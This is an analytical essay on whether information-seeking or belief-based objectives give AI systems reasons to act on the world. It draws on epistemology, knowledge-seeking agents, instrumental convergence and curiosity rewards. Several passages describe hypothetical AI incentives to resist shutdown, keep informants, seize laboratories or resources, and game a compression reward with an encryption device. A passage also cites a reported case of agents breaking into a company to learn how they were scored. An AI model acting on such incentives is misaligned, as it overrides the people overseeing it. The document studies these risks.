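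For a fixed question whose answer cannot change, this difference disappears over the whole sequence if the system gives earlier and later rewards equal weight. The gains from two runs add up to 0.742 bits, the same as the improvement in the expected logarithmic score from the first forecast to the last. If the answer can change between steps, or the system can move on to new questions, the gains no longer add up to the improvement in any single forecast. The translation therefore works well for the fixed-question objective but poorly for open-ended learning progress.

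Expected and actual scores can also differ. Suppose the results of the earlier test, which a system wrongly believes to be 90% reliable, are in fact random. Someone who knew the real mechanism would give the system's forecasts an average score of −1.737 with the test and −1 without it. A system trained on actual scores could learn to avoid the test, while one trained on computed information gain would keep choosing it. A system can therefore learn different things from two objectives that are equivalent for planning. For an open scientific question, nobody can calculate the actual score because nobody knows the answer.

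### What the rewritten reward is about

Defenders of the view that a belief objective is not a goal about the world can accept the mathematics and argue that it supports them. A reward of 1 for a correct guess depends on the world only through whether the guess matches it. If the other mechanism were real, the system could earn just as much by making the other guess. Satsangi and colleagues describe such a system as having "no preference for one state over another", as long as it knows which state it is in. The prediction also cannot bring about what it predicts, since prediction actions by definition change nothing outside the system. A chess program is different because it earns less for a lost game than for a won one, whatever it says about the result.

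The reply is right about the answer to the question. It is much weaker about everything that affects whether the system can find the answer. In the rewritten problem, the best total reward from a belief state b with several steps left is

V(b) = max over predictions of Σ b(s) R(s, prediction) + max over normal actions of the expected V(next b)

Satsangi and colleagues derived this split to save computing time, but it also shows why the system chooses each kind of action. The system chooses its prediction only for the immediate payoff, because the prediction has no later effects. It chooses the normal action, which earns nothing at the time, entirely for its effect on later belief states and so on later payoffs.

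For the robot with the closed box, the state now includes both the object and the position of the lid, and the reward is 1 for naming the object correctly. That reward has no term for the lid either, but the robot has reason to remove it, because the best plan that leaves the lid on is worth 0.5 and the best plan that removes it is worth 0.9. Similarly, an ordinary delivery robot whose reward counts only parcels delivered has reason to open a door that stands in the way.

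Satsangi and colleagues assume in their main model that choosing a camera cannot move the person it watches, but they state that the proofs of equivalence do not use this assumption and also hold when actions change the state. Even with cameras that could not affect the person, planning further ahead changed when the system used them. When it could use the cameras only 15 times in 50 steps, a planner that looked one step ahead used up its allowance as fast as it could, while one that looked further ahead saved its allowance for moments of high uncertainty.

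The formal results are evidence against a difference in kind between belief rewards and ordinary rewards in planning. For any finite, convex belief reward, there is an ordinary reward that ranks every plan the same way, including plans that move lids or ration cameras. Designers therefore cannot infer that a system has no reason to act on the world just because its objective is a function of its beliefs. The results do not show that such a system is as dangerous as one with an arbitrary goal. A reward for correct predictions is the same whichever answer is true, provided the system can learn either one equally well, and many rewards lack even that neutrality.

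## The case that it depends on whether beliefs or actions are judged

The equivalence between belief rewards and ordinary rewards holds for systems that choose actions. A predictor doesn't choose actions, although its designers can grade it with the same logarithmic score. Some philosophers think this difference matters more than the formula. They hold that accuracy works differently as a standard for beliefs than as a purpose for actions, and that a rule suited to one can give absurd results for the other. They developed this view for human believers, in a debate over *accuracy-first epistemology*, which treats accuracy as the basic good of belief and explains the rules of rational belief as means to it.

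### Direction of fit

The view builds on an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man puts margarine in his basket, the mistake is in what he did, and he wouldn't fix it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man took margarine, the mistake is in her record, and she should correct it.

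The list stands for the man's desires, which have a *world-to-mind* direction of fit because acting on them should bring the world into line with them. The record stands for the detective's beliefs, which have a *mind-to-world* direction of fit because they should come into line with the world. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein derive two standards of value from this contrast. An action is good to the extent that it makes the world satisfy a desire. A belief is good to the extent that it is accurate, and it is no better for having made itself accurate. They write that if God believes there is light when there is none, the belief has no epistemic value at that point, even if it later causes light.

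### The bribe in the garden

The two standards usually agree, because what someone believes about a thing seldom affects it. In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves published a case in which they disagree. Emily is walking in a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten other children are in a summerhouse, and each may come out in a minute. They can read her mind. If she assigns probability x to there being a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x. If she believes her eyes, so that x is 1, each has a 50% chance of coming out. If she can convince herself that the grass is empty, so that x is 0, all ten will come out, and she can be certain that they will.

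Squared error is a convenient way to score her. For each proposition, it is the square of the gap between her probability and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. It is a proper scoring rule, so her best forecast for each summerhouse child is the real chance, and her expected error on that child is the chance of coming out times the chance of staying in. Her total expected loss is therefore

(1 − x)² + 10 × (0.5x)(1 − 0.5x) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

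Her loss is 2.5 if she believes her eyes, all from uncertainty about the summerhouse, and 1 if she denies the child, all from the child she denies. The loss rises throughout the range from x = 0 to x = 1, so partial doubt is also worse than denial. At a probability of 0.5, for example, the loss is 2.125. This ranking depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. With four, the loss would be exactly 1 for every value of x, and with fewer than four, believing her eyes would give the lowest loss.

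Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe", and intuitively a rational person would refuse it. She found that a version of causal decision theory, which ranks options by their effects, handles most cases in which beliefs affect the facts. But she also found that no decision theory for beliefs seems to give the intuitive answer in cases like this one. She took that as support for the view that rational belief, as people ordinarily understand it, is not a matter of getting the best consequences.

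### Scoring the state and scoring the act

Konek and Levinstein reply that people who feel torn about Emily conflate the question of which beliefs best describe the garden with the question of which beliefs it would benefit her to adopt. The expected squared errors below, summed over all eleven children, show the difference. Each column holds the garden fixed.

| Belief state | Error if the ten have a 50% chance of coming out | Error if all ten are certain to come out |
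|---|---|---|
| Child here, the others 50–50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No child here, the others certain to come | 6 | 1 |
| Child here, the others certain to come | 5 | 0 |

Judging a belief state means comparing the rows within a column. If Emily believes her eyes, the garden is the one in the first column, and no other state would describe it better than hers. If she takes the bribe, the garden is the one in the second column, and the state in the bottom row would describe it perfectly, so she ought to prefer that state to her own.

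To judge the act of adopting a state, we must let the column change too, because the children react to what she adopts. The penalty is then 2.5 for believing her eyes and 1 for taking the bribe. Adopting the beliefs on the bottom row would have a penalty of 5. She would again believe there is a child on the grass, so the other ten would have only a 50% chance of coming out.

In symbols, if q is the belief state under assessment and w is a way the garden might be, the two expected losses are

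State: Σ P(w) × loss(q, w)

Act: Σ P(w if Emily adopts q) × loss(q, w)

Konek and Levinstein conclude that taking the bribe is the best act for someone who wants only accuracy, but that the beliefs she ends up with are irrational. They see nothing paradoxical in this. It may likewise be practical to make yourself believe, against the evidence, that your partner is faithful.

The formula for states would be just as wrong if applied to acts. In another of their examples, someone decides each evening whether to turn on the oven. Whether he eats well or goes hungry, he is better off without the gas bill, so under a rule that holds those outcomes fixed, he would leave the oven off every night.

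Konek and Levinstein need a further premise to reach their verdict on Emily. After taking the bribe, she is certain that the grass is empty, and her expected error is 0 by her own probabilities. They therefore require her to estimate accuracy from the objective chances that her evidence gives her, even where her own probabilities differ from those chances. They admit that this rule isn't fully general, since a different bribe could reward false beliefs about the chances.

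### Can a believer refuse every bribe?

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, dispute the arithmetic. Emily's beliefs about eleven children commit her to beliefs about every combination of them, and Joyce and Weatherson think all of these should count. There are 2,048 complete descriptions of which children are on the lawn. Her total squared error over these descriptions is 0.999 if she believes her eyes and 2 if she takes the bribe, so by this count the bribe makes her beliefs less accurate. An error of 2 is the worst possible for coherent beliefs, and she gets it because she is certain of a complete description that is false.

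This removes Greaves's example but not the problem, as Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge. Suppose someone gives one proposition a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5, and both match the chances. If she raises the first probability to 0.91, the second proposition will certainly be true. Doing so would increase her expected squared error on the first proposition by 0.0001 and reduce it on the second by 0.25.

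Selim Berker objects to such trades on principle, because he holds that a belief's effect on the accuracy of other beliefs is irrelevant to whether it is justified. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* reports Berker's case of a patient who will recover if she believes she will, although 80% of people with her illness do not recover. Intuitively, she has no duty to believe that she will recover. Joyce and Weatherson think the ban on trade-offs goes too far. A forecaster who gives 0.4 to rain next week and 0.4 to no rain can cut his average squared error from 0.26 to 0.25 by moving both to 0.5, whether or not it rains. One of his two probabilities gets worse, so the ban would forbid a change he should make.

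Michael Caie, by contrast, accepts the trades even when they lead to incoherent beliefs. In Carr's version of his argument, a yoga student will manage a handstand only if she gives success a probability of 0.5 or less. Her most accurate option is 0.5 for success and 0 for failure, with a total squared error of 0.25. If her probabilities have to add up to 1, the best she can do is 0.5 for each, with a total squared error of 0.5. Caie concludes that it can be rational to have probabilities that don't add up to 1.

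James Joyce had already answered Caie in 2013, in terms close to Konek and Levinstein's. He compared the case to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable forecaster has put a fortune in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave a smaller prize behind. Causal decision theorists tell the player to take both the box and the prize, since the choice can't change what is already in the box. But if the player were offered, before the forecast, a pill that would make them leave the smaller prize, the same theorists would advise taking it. Taking the pill is rational even though it causes an irrational choice. Similarly, adopting the incoherent probabilities could be the right choice even if the resulting belief state is defective.

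Carr replies with a handstand case in which the student's chance of success equals the probability she gives it. Being certain of either success or failure guarantees her a perfect accuracy score, and unlike Caie's pair, that certainty is coherent and has no defect of its own. Its only fault is that she jumped to it from 0.5 without evidence, but she should make that jump if she is pursuing accuracy. Anyone who follows Joyce's approach would therefore have to both praise and condemn the same step.

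The example also shows that the formula for states is unusual, because it does not estimate the accuracy the student would have if she adopted a belief. She knows that if she became certain of success, her error would be 0. Yet the formula, applied from a starting probability of 0.5, gives that certainty an expected error of 0.5 and gives staying at 0.5 an expected error of 0.25. Carr keeps the formula as a way of scoring sets of probabilities considered as mathematical objects, but gives up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy.

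Konek and Levinstein keep accuracy as the aim but restrict how one may reach it. A man who wants a present to suit his partner could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The present would match her desire, but he should have achieved the match by finding out what she wanted. Rational beliefs, they argue, are a means to accuracy achieved by fitting beliefs to the world, rather than by changing the world to fit the beliefs. So they and Carr agree that one should grade beliefs with the world held fixed, but disagree about why.

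In *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, Schwarz doubts that we can learn anything about direction of fit from the garden case, the best-known example. He thinks Emily's bribed beliefs are irrational because they clash with what she sees, and would be irrational even if the other children ignored her. His objection weakens that example. It doesn't apply to Carr's handstand case, where the student sees nothing that certainty would contradict, but intuitions about that case differ. Carr finds uncertainty perfectly reasonable, while Greaves, on Carr's account, accepts that only certainty is rational. The distinction between states and acts is clear enough mathematically, but there is less agreement that rationality follows it.

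### Choosing what to investigate

Konek and Levinstein treat research as action. Their formula for acts covers anything that might affect the accuracy of someone's beliefs, and their examples include building the Large Hadron Collider and reading a sister's diary. A person who does neither may miss some truths, but her beliefs are not irrational for that reason. They write that the assessment of such acts is practical "whether you care primarily about accuracy or apple pie".

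In the enzyme example, the standard for states applies to the 50–50 belief that the old measurements support, and the standard for acts applies to ordering the run with the added molecule. LawZero's defence of its predictor makes the same distinction, covering the predictor's beliefs but not its acts.

Even as a standard for acts, accuracy has rivals. Carr (2025), in *Interventions in inquiry*, examines the *norms of inquiry*, which govern how people go about finding things out. One might expect a good inquirer to choose whatever will make her later beliefs most accurate. Carr imagines an urn with an unknown mix of white and blue balls and someone who wants to know the chance that a draw will be blue. She can watch a series of draws and update her beliefs, or she can pour in blue dye and be certain that the chance is 1. In another case, a birdwatcher wants to know where a flock will be next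 January. He can study sightings, or he can build a sanctuary so lavish that the birds are sure to settle in it. Expected accuracy favours the dye and the sanctuary. Carr argues that good inquiry requires neither, because its aim is to discover truths and not to create them. (Expected information gain gives the dye no credit if the prior already allows for the dyeing, because the answer is then settled before anyone draws a ball.)

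Carr doubts that acts of inquiry form a separate class, which makes it hard to rule out pouring dye as one. Eating a taco provides evidence that the salsa hasn't gone off, so if gathering evidence is enough to make an act inquiry, almost any act counts. If she is right, a designer cannot make an information-seeking system safe by limiting it to "purely epistemic" actions, because no natural boundary separates them from other actions.

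Carr explores a different restriction, on which truths are worth learning. Accuracy about a proposition p would count only if, for every available act a,

chance(p if a) = chance(p)

In the urn case, learning that a drawn ball is blue would then have no value to the inquiry, but learning that it would have been blue with or without the dye still would. The restriction also allows a biologist to add a new species to an ecosystem to see how the others respond, since how they would respond doesn't depend on whether she adds it. But, oddly, it often gives no value to learning the answer to one's own question. It would also fail as a standard for beliefs, which should be coherent even about things the believer controls. Carr sets out the proposal without endorsing or rejecting it.

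Restricting the objective to facts beyond the robot's control would still leave the robot some reasons to act on the world. It would have no reason to swap the object in the closed box for one that is easier to recognise, but it would still have a reason to take off the lid.

### Training a machine on the same score

These philosophers describe what a rational believer ought to think, but an optimisation procedure need not conform to that standard. Whether training preserves their distinction depends on what stays fixed while the computer calculates the score.

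Suppose engineers build a forecaster for Emily's garden, and the children respond to its probabilities instead of hers. The engineers could train it on a log of past afternoons when each of the ten children had a 50% chance of coming out. Changing a forecast cannot change the log, so training favours the accurate forecast, which has an expected error of 2.5, over the bribed one, which has 6. Alternatively, they could release several versions into the garden and keep the one with the lowest error. They would then keep the version that denies the child, because its error is 1 and the accurate version's is 2.5. Both procedures use squared error, but the first uses it to grade beliefs and the second to select behaviour. LawZero's requirement of consequence invariance forbids the second procedure.

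Even a forecaster trained repeatedly on fixed records may not settle on an answer. Konek and Levinstein describe an employee whose boss will promote her if she thinks her chances are below 50% and refuse if she doesn't. The accurate probability is therefore 1 if her own estimate is below 50% and 0 otherwise. They accept that no belief she could hold would be rational. If engineers retrained a forecaster in her position after each decision, using only the latest outcome, its forecast would swing between 0 and 1.

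A believer also has knowledge that a machine may lack. If Emily follows Konek and Levinstein, she can consult what she knows about the chances and see that her bribed beliefs are wrong. The version of a machine that wins in the garden may have only the probabilities it won with, and its expected error is 0 according to those probabilities, so its designers would have to supply an outside check.

In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) draw a related distinction between an accuracy score that a theorist uses to assess someone and one that represents what the person herself values. They think such values show at least partly in her behaviour. Engineers who train a predictor on a log use the score to assess the predictor. But if they train a system to choose actions that raise the score, it will behave much like a person who values accuracy herself, whether or not a machine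 can value anything.

An experiment selector takes actions, even if engineers train part of it on a log of finished experiments, because it uses what it learned from the log to choose the next run. Konek and Levinstein say that their standard covers which states believers should avoid, not what they should do, so it doesn't limit which experiments the selector may choose.

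## Whether seeking information gives reasons to change the world

An experiment selector that acts over many steps can prepare for an experiment as well as choose one. It might clean a sensor before taking a reading or stop someone from throwing away a sample it will need tomorrow. The simplest objective that could give it reasons to do such things is expected information gain about one fixed question, whose answer the system cannot change. Probability theory puts two limits on what this objective can reward.

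### Limits on what a system can expect to learn

A system cannot expect its own experiments to move its beliefs towards a particular answer. Let P(θ) be the prior probability of a hypothesis θ, and P(θ | y) its probability after result y. Before the experiment, the average of the possible posteriors is

Σ P(y) P(θ | y) = Σ P(θ, y) = P(θ)

where the sums run over all possible results. The first step follows from the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the results must occur. The second enzyme run, for example, takes the probability of the favoured mechanism from 90% to 98.8% with a probability of 0.82 and to 50% with a probability of 0.18, which averages 90%. The same holds for a whole series of runs, even if the system decides after each result whether to continue.

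This equation fixes the average probability after a test, but not how widely the possible results spread around it. Suppose a drug company wants its system to end up slightly in favour of the profitable mechanism. The company could choose a test with a 5/6 chance of raising the probability from 50% to 60% and a 1/6 chance of cutting it to 0. The average is still 50%, but the company will usually get a result it likes. A system that maximises expected information gain would choose the run with the added molecule instead, because that run has an expected gain of 0.531 bits, against only 0.191 for the company's test.

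The proof uses the system's own probabilities and assumes that it updates on every result by Bayes' rule. If its model of the test is wrong, someone who knows better may be able to predict which way its beliefs will shift. For example, the system might think a test is 90% reliable when in fact the test points to the first mechanism 80% of the time, whatever the truth. An outsider who knew this would expect the system's probability for that mechanism to rise from 50% to 74%. The last step of the proof also fails if the experiment can change the answer, as the dye does in Carr's urn.

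The other limit is on the total. Let H₀ be the entropy of the prior and Hₜ the entropy after t experiments. The expected gains from n experiments add up to

E[H₀ − H₁] + E[H₁ − H₂] + … + E[Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ] = H₀ − E[Hₙ] ≤ H₀

The terms in between cancel, and entropy is never negative, so the total cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. For a million equally likely answers, the limit is 19.9 bits. Scoring each result by relative entropy gives the same limit on average, but a single sequence can exceed it. A system that goes from 50% to 90% and back to 50% scores 0.531 + 0.737 = 1.268 bits on a question with only 1 bit of initial uncertainty.

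There is no limit if the prior has infinite entropy, which can happen when it is spread over infinitely many hypotheses. Even when the total is finite, the system may never have a reason to stop. After ten runs at 90% reliability, the expected remaining entropy on the enzyme question is about 0.003 bits. An eleventh run would still be expected to remove some of it, so a system with no penalty for further runs would continue.

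### The value of a better sensor

Suppose a system has to find out which of two equally likely objects is in front of it, and its sensor identifies the right one 60% of the time. One reading provides 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits of information. If a repair made the sensor right 90% of the time, a reading would provide 0.531 bits, about eighteen times as much. The system therefore has a reason to repair the sensor, just as the robot with the closed box had a reason to remove the lid.

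It will act on that reason only if it plans far enough ahead. Suppose the repair takes one step and reveals nothing by itself. A planner that looks one step ahead will take a reading from the bad sensor, since 0.029 bits is more than 0. A planner that looks two steps ahead can compare taking two readings from the bad sensor, worth 0.057 bits together, with repairing the sensor and taking one reading, worth 0.531 bits.

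A very long horizon can weaken the case for the repair again. If the sensor's errors are independent, about 28 readings at 60% are as informative as one at 90%, and enough readings from either sensor would bring the system close to the full 1 bit. A system that gives late gains the same weight as early ones therefore loses little by collecting more readings instead of repairing the sensor. Repair is worthwhile when readings are scarce or hard to get, or when the system gives less weight to later gains. It is also worthwhile when the errors are not independent. If a smear on the lens causes the same mistake every time, for example, more readings won't help.

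Any physical condition that affects later observations has a value of this kind. Let Vₙ(b, s) be the most that a system with belief state b can expect to gain in n steps if the physical conditions are s. Its reason to bring about s instead of s′ is then worth

Vₙ(b, s) − Vₙ(b, s′)

For a fixed question, both terms lie between 0 and the entropy of b, so the value of changing the world can never exceed the system's remaining uncertainty.

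| What the system might do | How it could raise later gains | Planning it needs | Actions it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a sensor | Each reading reveals more | Two steps | Control of the sensor |
| Build an instrument | New kinds of observation become possible | The time to build it and then use it | Tools and materials |
| Keep access to a sample or an informant | A planned observation can still take place | As far as that observation | Influence over whoever controls access |
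| Gain money, energy or computing power | The system can run more or better experiments | Usually long, since resources reveal nothing by themselves | The ability to trade, build or take |
| Stay in operation | The system can make its later observations | Beyond the next observation | Some way to affect a shutdown |

AutoDiscovery only analyses existing datasets, so it cannot directly do most of these things. A laboratory robot could repair its sensor, but it would need much wider powers to raise money or keep an informant from leaving.

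A system makes no further observations once someone switches it off, so the value of staying in operation is the information it still expects to gain. A system that is 50–50 between two answers expects to gain 0.862 bits in total from three runs that are each 90% reliable. A 10% risk of shutdown before the first run therefore reduces its expected gain by 0.086 bits. After ten runs, it expects to gain only 0.003 more bits, and the same risk reduces that by less than 0.0003. The reason to avoid shutdown fades as the system approaches an answer, though it would not if the objective were open-ended learning progress.

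### Knowledge-seeking agents

Some AI theorists have studied an extreme version of the fixed question, namely which of all possible environments the system is in. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) replaced the reward with knowledge. The resulting agent needs no external rewards, and its only goal is to explore its world completely and optimally.

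Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper from the same year, define the utility of a history h of actions and observations as

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments that are consistent with h. The agent does best when its experience rules out as much of that weight as possible by some fixed point in the future. Suppose four environments have a weight of 1/4 each. An action that produces the same observation in all of them leaves a weight of 1 and has a utility of −1. An action that produces a different observation in each leaves a weight of 1/4 and has a utility of −1/4, so the agent takes that one.

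This definition suits worlds without randomness, but in worlds with randomness it also rewards noise. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore defined an agent, KL-KSA, that maximises expected information gain about the environment. Under the definition in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this is the same quantity as in the enzyme example, applied to a far larger question.

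The main theorems are about how well such agents learn in the long run. Orseau proved that his 2011 agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of horizon functions (rules for weighting the future), meaning that the value of its behaviour approaches the best achievable value over time. Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA comes to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may stop exploring once it has found an acceptable way to earn rewards. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) adds exploration by information gain to a reward-seeking agent and proves that its policy approaches the best possible reward with probability 1. One lemma in the proof equates the expected information gain of an exploratory expedition with the expected prediction error, so when exploring would yield no more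 information, the agent has no prediction errors left to correct.

Aslanides tested small versions of these agents in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. When the agent modelled each square separately, the one that sought information gain had visited every reachable square well before step 200, and it still had a little to learn about them. (Agents built on the older, entropy-seeking definition did worse, and in another test they got stuck on a source of noise.)

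The theory also supports the idea that an information seeker has a reason to stay in operation. Orseau and colleagues proved that the knowledge-seeking agent KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau describes a trap as a place where every observation would be the same whatever the agent did. An agent rewarded for predicting its future might enter one deliberately, but a knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing from doing so. Permanent shutdown resembles such a trap because it also ends learning.

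Ring and Orseau examined the risk of interference more directly by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent has to prevent such changes to keep choosing its actions intelligently, but that it doesn't become a pure "survival agent", whose only aim is to keep its original program. Their argument uses a simpler agent that scores 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent would score 0 if the environment replaced its program with one that receives only predictable inputs, so it needs to keep its program. But keeping the program doesn't guarantee a surprise, so the agent also has to explore. By contrast, a reward-seeking agent that can set its own reward signal to the maximum has nothing further to do except survive.

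Ring and Orseau present these points as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it pursues the objective its designers gave it. This conclusion is about whether the objective works as intended, and an agent could still harm people even if it does.

The results also depend on strong assumptions. The agents weigh every computable environment, which no real computer can do. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, found that when the agent has a finite lifetime, an algorithm can approach a nearly optimal policy by running longer, but nobody can tell when it has come close. The standard theory also places the process that picks the agent's actions outside the world. The agent therefore cannot properly represent damage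 to the computer that runs it, although, as Orseau points out in the MIRI interview, it can still predict that a falling anvil would crush its sensors and leave it with nothing more to observe. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) sets out to prove long-standing informal claims that AIXI-type agents fail as models of an agent inside its own world. The theorems therefore show the direction of the incentives for a planner with unlimited computing power, but they are poor evidence about how strongly a real system would respond to them.

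### From knowledge to resources

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) reaches a broader conclusion without assuming an ideal agent. He argues that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so a sufficiently intelligent agent is likely to pursue them. He calls this the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The aims he lists include preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, and gaining better technology and more resources.

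Bostrom's example closest to a belief objective is a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself, because both would let it calculate more digits. Bostrom writes that its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" if it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

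Pi, however, has no last digit, and each digit a computer has not yet worked out can provide up to 3.32 bits, because there are ten possibilities. A fixed question with a finite number of answers provides much less information. Bostrom discusses this sort of limit in a footnote about an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck its count. Each check would add less expected value than the one before, but if checking had no drawbacks and no other action had a higher expected value, the agent would never stop. The enzyme system is in the same position after its tenth run, with 0.003 bits left to gain.

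One objection is that a bounded objective also gives a system something to lose. Ten ordinary runs yield a total of 0.997 bits, and seizing a second laboratory could add at most 0.003. If the attempt carried a 1% risk of shutdown before the first run, that risk would lower the expected total by 0.01 bits, so the system would do better to leave the other laboratory alone. The objection holds only while the ordinary runs are still to come. Once they are over and the system has no other way to learn, doing nothing yields 0 bits, and even a risky attempt has a positive expected value.

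Bostrom himself adds several qualifications:

- **Cost.** An agent without cheap ways to gain resources, or to turn them into something useful, may do better not to try. Better technology would weaken this restraint.
- **Rivals.** His case for unlimited expansion is about a superintelligence with no serious opponents. Competitors may already have taken what is available, and he says that strategy among such agents is poorly understood.
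- **Expert help.** An agent with access to reliable advice may have little need for knowledge and intelligence of its own. By the same reasoning, an information seeker might find it cheaper to ask a chemist than to build a laboratory, although it would then have a reason to keep the chemist available.

These points don't refute the general argument, but they make its conclusion much more conditional. A selector that proposes one experiment at a time, can't place orders and pays for every run has little reason to accumulate anything. As designers remove those restrictions, more of Bostrom's list applies.

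Bostrom mostly discusses information as a means to some other goal, and it seems to have been a means in the best-known recent incident too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that broke into an outside company seemed to be trying mainly to understand how an evaluation scored them.

### Whether curiosity would protect people

Elon Musk draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of objective. When he introduced his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said it would build a good artificial general intelligence whose overarching purpose was "just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023). He has since presented that purpose as a safety measure, saying that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI" (*Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity*, The News International, early 2026). He reasons that a curious AI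 would preserve people because they are more interesting than gas, dust and asteroids. In remarks reported by Gizmodo, he adds that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go, and would therefore care about "propagating humanity into the future".

Musk repeated the idea in a podcast with his biographer Walter Isaacson on 20 October 2026. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, he would build curiosity about the whole universe into AI so that it values human civilisation as a sample of evolution. He expects a superintelligence to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance instead of ruling over them.

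This argument is partly right. A system that destroys a unique source of evidence can learn nothing more from it. If a system is uncertain about people and has no substitute for them as a source of evidence, expected information gain gives it a reason not to wipe them out, at least for the time being.

But a reason to study something can also be a reason to interfere with it. The enzyme system learned about the mechanism only by adding a chemical to the sample. Many questions about people are similar. Watching a town may not show which of two causes explains its habits, but changing one of them might. A system rewarded only for what it learns would intervene whenever that was more informative, and it would consider the townspeople's objections only if they affected the evidence. Even in Musk's example of a nature reserve, humans decide how much land the chimpanzees get.

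Comparing humanity with asteroids also leaves out the other uses a powerful system could make of the matter and energy that people depend on, such as building telescopes, particle accelerators and computers. For people to be safe on Musk's argument, preserving them in good conditions would have to teach the system more than any other use of the same resources. He gives an intuition for this but no argument. A small protected population, or detailed records of a larger one, might also provide most of the information about humanity that a curious system would seek, using far fewer resources.

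Musk's proposal makes human survival a means to the system's goal, and Bostrom had already warned against relying on arrangements of this kind. He allows that promoting human welfare might sometimes be the best way for an agent to reach its goal. People would then be safe only as long as that remained true, because their welfare is not part of the goal itself.

Critics have also questioned how much weight Musk gives to human survival. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads him as willing to accept a future without people if the AIs in it are conscious and intelligent, and describes safety work at xAI as quite bad. The argument about curiosity could be sound even if these criticisms of Musk and his company are fair.

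In an interview broadcast on 1 December 2026, Musk gave a different reason for keeping people around. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports his suggestion that humans, who are resilient in Earth's environment, could serve as a safeguard if advanced digital systems proved vulnerable. This reason also depends on people being useful to the machines, and it would no longer hold if the machines became reliable. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a translation of that interview under the same main title, also includes his proposal that an AI could aim to maximise the overall freedom of action of all humanity. Such a goal would be a world-state reward that refers to people directly.

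How long a system's curiosity could protect people depends on what it is curious about. If it has to settle a fixed question about humanity, the entropy bound limits how much it can still learn from people, and its reason to preserve them shrinks as it learns. Open-ended curiosity might protect people for longer, since they keep doing new things, but it would also keep giving the system reasons to gather instruments and resources.

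## Whether a system gains by manufacturing things to learn

A system with an open-ended objective can keep searching for subjects it can still learn from. It may also be able to create something to learn by hiding a fact from itself and then finding it out.

### Compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. His paper *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) starts from the idea that understanding data means finding a shorter description of it. For example, Newton's law of gravity takes a few symbols to write, and someone who knows it needs far fewer bits to record how apples fall.

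In Schmidhuber's design, the system stores its whole history of actions and observations, and a compressor keeps looking for shorter ways to encode that history. Each time it finds one, the system receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. A reinforcement learning algorithm then picks actions it predicts will lead to more savings.

The reward depends on how much compression improves, not on how compact the history already is. A robot sitting in the dark soon compresses its unchanging view to almost nothing, while one facing a screen of white noise can never compress what it sees. Schmidhuber calls both situations boring because neither allows further progress. His system would look for something in between, such as a song with an unfamiliar pattern that a listener can learn after a few hearings.

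He argues that the same drive lies behind science and art. Physicists set up experiments that produce data governed by laws they don't yet know. Artists combine familiar things so that a regularity nobody had noticed lets the whole be described in fewer bits than its parts separately. He thinks the main difference is that scientists state the regularity formally, whereas someone looking at a painting may only feel the progress.

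Schmidhuber defines curiosity as a desire to "create or discover" regular data of a new kind, so making new things to learn is part of this objective from the start. A composer who writes a fugue, for example, is creating such data.

### The encryption device

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. According to a live report in The New Atlantis (2009), he said that the change in the number of bits is what counts, and gave the dark room as an example of boredom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected during the questions, and he recounts the exchange in MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), a transcript of one of his talks. As Yudkowsky remembers it, Schmidhuber proposed better compression of environmental data as the only goal an advanced AI would need. Yudkowsky agreed that science helps with compression, but said the system would get the most reward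 by building a machine that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s with a secret key, shows the system the result and later reveals the key.

Suppose the machine encrypts a billion 1s with a 256-bit key. To a learner with limited computing power, the output looks random, so storing it takes a billion bits. When the machine reveals the key, the learner can replace the output with the key, a decryption program and a note that the message was a billion 1s. If the learner already had the decryption program, it saves almost 999,999,744 bits. The machine can then pick a new key and start again.

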